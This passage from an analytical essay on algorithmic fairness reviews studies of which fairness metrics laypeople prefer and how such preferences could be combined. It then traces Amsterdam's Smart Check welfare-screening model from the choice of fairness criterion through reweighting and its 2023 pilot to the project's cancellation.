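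Participants also compared pairs of cases and said whether the algorithm should treat both the same. In most scenarios they hardly agreed with one another, which is discouraging for individual fairness because it depends on an accepted measure of similarity.

### Choosing criteria for credit decisions

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, a study first released in 2025, gave people much more to decide. Their participants had no training in AI but could one day be judged by a credit model. Using data on 1,000 German loan applicants, each spent nearly two hours choosing which attributes to protect, a metric for each, and how large a gap to tolerate. The 26 people who focused on outcomes made 128 pairings of an attribute with a metric:

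| Criterion | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A criterion of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Demographic parity among people alike in some relevant way | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | 3 |
| Plain demographic parity | 0 |

Only six of the 26 participants used the same metric throughout. Participants protected about six attributes each. Most included sex and age, but 15 also included whether the applicant had a telephone, and ten included the purpose of the loan. Their tolerances were also strict, averaging between 3 and 6 per cent for some of the most popular pairings, compared with the 20 per cent that the four-fifths rule allows.

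The criterion participants preferred was a simpler version of the one Kusner and colleagues defined. Like the Unfairness Score, it changes only one entry in a person's record. People often chose it because they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant facts, but it detects only their direct influence.

The researchers had recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because those four judged fairness by which facts the model used, such as ability to repay, and not by its results. A follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many others think this way too. Its 18 participants first described fairness in their own words. They then saw eight standard metrics as examples and built their own criteria with help from software and a researcher. Fourteen people wrote criteria about outcomes and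 12 wrote criteria about procedure, including eight who did both.

Participants produced 47 criteria, 18 of which were about procedure. Ten of these banned certain facts from the training data, and the others limited or ranked how much each fact could count. One participant wanted credit history to count most, and sex and age not to count at all. Another 15 criteria applied a standard metric, but only two concerned age or sex.

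Curators can carry out the bans these participants asked for, because banning a fact is a decision about the dataset. If curators kept a column such as sex for testing only, they would satisfy most of the bans and still let auditors compare the groups.

### Do people understand the metrics?

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (September 2026), Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people understood the metrics they were shown. They built a dashboard for a recruitment tool that suggests vacancies to job seekers, using invented data on 10,000 candidates. The dashboard showed four metrics, including demographic parity and the impact ratio, and combined them into an overall score. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

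Of the 70 people, 42 correctly identified the group that the tool treated worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group, and 14 were wrong. But the median score on a test of how well they understood the dashboard was 40 per cent beforehand and 43 per cent afterwards. People who did better on the test were no better at finding the worst-treated group, probably because the dashboard made it easy to see which groups had low scores.

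People's confidence correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and much more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics (0.51). Human resources staff did no better than job seekers.

The test may understate what people knew about the metrics themselves, since 72 per cent of the marks involved the dashboard's overall score and only 16 per cent were explicitly for knowing what a metric meant. Still, these metrics are easy to get wrong. A high impact ratio means that the groups get suggestions at nearly equal rates, so it is roughly right to believe that a high ratio means an algorithm is fair. Verheyden and colleagues nevertheless give this belief as an example of a misunderstanding.

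### Why the answers differ

| Study | Question | Options | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, crime and cancer | Which of two models is more discriminatory? | Four group criteria | Demographic parity |
| Cheng and colleagues, child welfare | Does this approach suit this attribute? | Two group criteria, or leaving the attribute out | Equalised odds, slightly |
| Luo and colleagues, credit, 26 people | Which metric suits this attribute? | Eight metrics, or one of your own | Counterfactual fairness |
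| Luo and colleagues, credit, 18 people | What does fairness mean to you? | Anything participants could describe | Rules about procedure |

Part of the difference comes from the options participants were given. The 2019 study offered no individual criteria, but in the first credit study the two individual criteria accounted for 49 of the 128 choices. How the question is asked also matters, because the word "discriminatory" draws attention to which groups a model flags, while asking about one attribute at a time encourages a different answer for each.

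The setting may also change what people think others are owed. An applicant who would repay seems to have a claim to a loan, which makes equal opportunity attractive, but a family under investigation has no similar claim to a particular score. The studies' participants also differed. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) lists education, computer literacy, gender, culture and a person's role among the influences on judgements of fairness. The four studies differ in most of these respects, so comparing them can't show which matters most.

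Other researchers tend to leave out these conditions when they cite the findings. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) justifies using demographic parity partly by saying that it captures laypeople's idea of fairness better than other metrics. Verheyden and colleagues included demographic parity for its fit with human intuition and cited Cheng and colleagues, although participants in that study had slightly preferred equalised odds. A company could probably get public support for a particular criterion by choosing the right question.

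### Combining preferences that conflict

Even people who understand the options may disagree. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of their views on who should get a donation. For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and its ranking counted as its owner's vote. On past data, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

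The votes were combined with the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place in every ranking. The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose 100 people rank three fairness criteria:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Predictive parity | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
| 35 | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
| 20 | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |

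If only first choices count, predictive parity wins, although 55 people rank it last. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, demographic parity wins by 55 to 45. Under the Borda rule, with two points for first place and one for second, equalised odds wins with 120 points against 90 for each of the others. Whoever picks the voting rule is therefore making another value judgement.

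Averaging people's weights, as metric elicitation makes possible, can give a minority less than its proportionate say, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) prove for a simple two-group model in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* Suppose 80 per cent of people care only about wrong flags and 20 per cent only about missed cases. The average weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the minority prevails only when the difference in missed cases is more than four times the difference in wrong flags. If the two differences are independent and follow the same bell curve, this happens in about 16 per cent of disputes, less than the minority's 20 per cent share of people. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If people can misstate their preferences to gain influence, the majority wins every dispute whenever the process reaches a stable outcome.

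Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who understand the metrics. This would prevent people who confidently misunderstand them from deciding the outcome, but it would also let whoever writes the comprehension test decide whose interests count. A person can misread a graph and still know exactly how a wrongful inspection harms them. It seems better to use the test to find out what needs explaining again.

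### When a majority chooses

A vote can burden a minority even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose the tax agency lets honest people choose between its original model, which wrongly flags group B less often than group A, and the alternative, which wrongly flags both groups at about the same rate. If all 500 honest people in group A and all 800 in group B vote to reduce their own risk, the original model wins, and those in group A remain four times as likely as those in group B to get a pointless visit.

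People don't always vote this way. In the second credit study, 13 of the 18 participants deliberately imagined themselves in other people's positions when looking for possible biases. But they had nothing at stake, and Luo and colleagues cite research in which people judged a system fairer when it had decided in their favour.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that if a culture assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority, a survey of its preferences will reproduce that prejudice. The fact that people prefer something doesn't show that they are right. A defender of consultation can accept this and let people choose only among criteria that meet a minimum standard of protection for every group. That standard would have to come from somewhere other than the vote, such as a constitution or discrimination law.

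### Who counts as affected?

The studies mostly recruited people who were easy to reach. Srivastava and colleagues recruited online workers rather than defendants or cancer patients, and these workers were younger and more liberal than the American population. Fewer than half of the 30 people in the first credit study had ever applied for a loan. Cheng and colleagues interviewed parents and social workers but not the children the tool is supposed to protect, who have at least as much at stake.

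A system can also harm people who have no obvious connection to it. Boston once used an algorithm to plan new school start times, aiming to cut the cost of buses and improve racial equity. According to Cheng and colleagues, the plan overlooked families with children at different schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible working hours, and the city never adopted it. These parents knew something the designers didn't, which is a strong argument for asking people early. The case also shows how hard it is to decide whom to ask, since a designer who had thought to ask these parents would already have noticed the problem.

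Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't settle the matter, because some people have far more to lose than others. A wrongly detained defendant loses much more than a taxpayer who helps fund the jail, but there are many more taxpayers.

### Can people refuse the system?

Metric elicitation requires a person who finds both models in a comparison unacceptable to click "I prefer this one" anyway, then turns the objection into a weight. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. Writing your own criterion is more expressive than choosing from a list, but a participant in the credit studies who set a tolerance of zero could only declare the model unfair, and nobody was required to withdraw it.

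*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participation in AI follows no shared principles and is largely unaccountable. An organisation can therefore consult people about a minor setting and then advertise the whole system as participatory.

Letting people veto any system that judges them would sometimes go too far. Tax evaders, for example, would refuse every inspection, and the public has an interest in collecting taxes. But if nobody outside the organisation can reject a system, people who think it shouldn't exist can only help decide how it will burden them. One answer is to let an elected body make the final decision, but require it to hear from affected people first and to include not building the system among the options.

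The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about fairness, so choosing a criterion requires a democratic procedure more than a better formula. Wong borrows four conditions from a framework for setting priorities in health care. Decision-makers must publish their choice and their reasons, fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant, people must be able to challenge and revise the decision, and someone must enforce these conditions.

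These conditions address some of the problems with voting. "Most of us are better off this way" would be a poor reason to give honest people in group A, so the majority would have to find a better one. The EU's draft standard on bias would fail the first condition, since only the provider and the authorities see the reasons for choosing a metric. But fair-minded people could still accept the reasons for two conflicting criteria, and somebody would then have to choose between them.

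Wong's approach also depends on people discussing the options, and this is the part with the least evidence. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) distinguishes combining separate preferences mathematically from involving citizens in civic decisions, and the studies here mostly combined preferences. Discussion might help people understand the metrics and change their minds. Even without discussion, ten of the 26 participants in the first credit study revised their priorities after working through the exercise alone. Discussion might also let confident people who have misunderstood a metric mislead the rest, as Verheyden and colleagues fear. And a group that reaches a clear view may have no power to act on it. An advisory body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council can object to a whole system, but other people decide whether to go ahead.

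## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: one choice of criterion followed from start to finish

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Smart Check would take over from caseworkers the job of picking out suspicious applications for investigators, who could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit them at home. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

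Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had earlier used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay back the excess. The city hoped to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from a joint investigation by Lighthouse, Trouw and MIT Technology Review.

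### Learning from past investigations

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. These facts didn't include sex, nationality or age, although the designers knew that other facts could act as proxies for them.

The label was whether an application was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The label did not require wrongdoing, so flagging an honest applicant whose papers justified a closer look could count as correct. Sennay Ghebreab, whose University of Amsterdam laboratory the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them.

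More than half of the training records had a positive label, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose that exactly half the training records were positive and that 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation. Suppose also that applications deserving investigation look the same in both settings, as do those that don't. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1, in the training data. In ordinary use, the odds are 7/93 of that. An applicant just above the cut-off would therefore seem more likely than not to need investigating, when the real chance was about 9 per cent.

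Long's formula implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed one at a cut-off of 56 per cent, and about a tenth as bad at a cut-off of 9 per cent.

### The Participation Council's advice

City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After further meetings it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports three objections:

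- Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of risk was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

Like many participants in the credit studies, the council's members judged the system largely by what information it used and whether it should exist, and none of these objections is about error rates.

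The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't answer the members' point about proportionality.

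### One model, four verdicts

In May 2022, the city's analysts found that the first model was biased against migrants and men. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse published these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap in points | Non-Dutch rate / Dutch rate |
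|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 18.5 | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 6.3 | 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 18.0 | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 4.0 | 1.29 |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these metrics, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants was wrong. Whether the model passes also depends on the tolerance. It would have passed only on false positive share if the city had allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points, and only on the false discovery rate if the city had allowed ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

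The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants had positive labels. These base rates are much closer to those in the training data than to the 7 per cent in ordinary practice, so the flags would probably have been less reliable in everyday use.

### Why false positive share?

The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

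The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree that can lead to this choice. If the concern is errors, the labels are trustworthy and the intervention is punitive, the tree offers three metrics. The choice among them depends on whom the user cares about: the false positive share for everyone in a group, the false discovery rate for flagged people, and the false positive rate for people who shouldn't have been flagged. The handbook adds that the false positive share is useful when there isn't enough information about the other outcomes.

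The tree can't determine which of these people matter most. In an earlier project on illegal holiday rentals, data scientists at the City of Amsterdam used the same tree and chose the false positive rate, reasoning that investigations burden citizens and should happen only when necessary.

If Smart Check's false positive share had been 13.7 per cent in both groups, it would have met the city's fairness criterion. A non-Dutch applicant whose application didn't merit investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

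On the tree's question about labels, the handbook says that people can generally trust the labels in most datasets, and suggests counterfactual fairness when they can't. The city had admitted that its own labels were subjective, so following the tree could have led it away from all three error metrics. The handbook also mislabels the formula for positive predictive value as equalised odds, so an analyst who followed it would test Northpointe's criterion while believing they were testing something close to ProPublica's.

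### Reweighting by nationality

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among applications with a positive label, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applications with a negative label, it did the opposite. This brought the groups' base rates closer together in the data, as other kinds of rebalancing do.

Afterwards, the false positive shares were almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and the team hadn't tried to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse also found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were now at a greater disadvantage, which the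 city hadn't checked for.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) concludes that reweighting may work well when the aim is to select groups at equal rates and there is evidence that one group is selected too often and another too rarely. Amsterdam instead aimed for equal false positive shares, which equal flag rates produce only if flags are equally reliable across groups. The paper also warns that parity metrics and overall accuracy can hide the harms of reweighting, and recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after.

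Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that correcting the average for migrants wouldn't guarantee fair treatment for migrant women, and that correcting for migrant women might still leave those in certain postcodes worse off.

### Was the trade-off guaranteed?

Lighthouse wrongly says it is "mathematically guaranteed" that, if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will widen the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. The theorems rule out certain combinations of exactly equal rates, but they don't imply that narrowing one gap must widen another.

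Lighthouse's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly removed the flags from about a third of flagged non-Dutch applicants, so that it flagged 34.58 per cent of each group. On average, this wouldn't change the share of flags that were wrong. The table shows the gaps between the groups in percentage points:

| Gap | First model | Some flags removed at random | Also more accurate for Dutch applicants |
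|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

Removing flags at random narrows four of the five gaps and leaves the fifth unchanged. It would be a poor policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more applications that need checking, but it shows there is no such guarantee.

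In the last column, the model also makes fewer wrong flags among Dutch applicants, so a third of the flags in each group are wrong. The model now meets the city's criterion as well as demographic parity and equal false discovery rates, which is possible even when base rates differ. All five gaps are smaller than in the first model. But the theorems show that the gap in false positive rates cannot also close unless the model makes no wrong flags.

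Reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates in Amsterdam, but this resulted from the method and the data and was not mathematically inevitable.

### The 2023 pilot

Before the pilot, the city told the public in the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases had reversed, and now ran in the same direction as the bias the city had found among its caseworkers.

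The city and the journalists describe the pilot differently:

| | City's accounts | Journalists' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 (Openresearch.amsterdam) or April to July (Algorithm Register) | June to August 2023 (Lighthouse Reports), after a planned start in March (Pulitzer Center) |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, and no better at finding applications that needed one |
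| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed |

The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in six. The actual numbers may have differed, but a 22 per cent difference in a pilot of this size could easily leave the city unsure whether the model was biased.

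The accounts of the model's performance are harder to reconcile. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse is right, anyone comparing the model with caseworkers has to use caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different.

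Lighthouse suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, because the difference between Western and non-Western applicants was smaller in the pilot than in the training data. That wouldn't directly explain the result for women, since the team hadn't reweighted by sex.

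### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias in the algorithm. After a technical session in March 2024, the city council agreed with his decision on 17 April. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the presentation of the final evaluation to February 2023, which is before the pilot and evidently a mistake for 2024.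 Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, which conflicts with Lighthouse's own methodology.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had shown they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

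In a blog post also called *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) would judge such a system by whether its outcomes are better than the existing procedure's, and would compensate people it wrongly classifies. That comparison seems essential, but it wouldn't have settled the matter here. The city would still have had to decide how to weigh needless investigations against missed errors, and the evidence on which process performed better was disputed.

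### Who made which choice?

Officials and data scientists made most of the decisions about what counted as fair. The accounts attribute the choice of false positive share to the city or its officials, without naming anyone. In the holiday rental project, data scientists and the department that would use the model jointly chose the metric, the groups and the features to check. Caseworkers also influenced Smart Check, probably without realising it, because their past judgements were used as its labels.

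Citizens changed which facts the model used, but couldn't stop it. The Participation Council no longer exists; the city council repealed the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's executive had proposed the repeal about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check, but the timing doesn't show that the two decisions were connected.

The elected city council was the last group involved, learning of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin. By then, the city had chosen the labels, the criterion and the weights. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

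The alderman stopped Smart Check because of the risk of discrimination. If the pilot had shown no bias, the Participation Council's objections about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong, but he would have had less reason to act on them. IJmker thought the city still had no policy on what counts as bias or when profiling is justified, and both questions apply to its caseworkers too.
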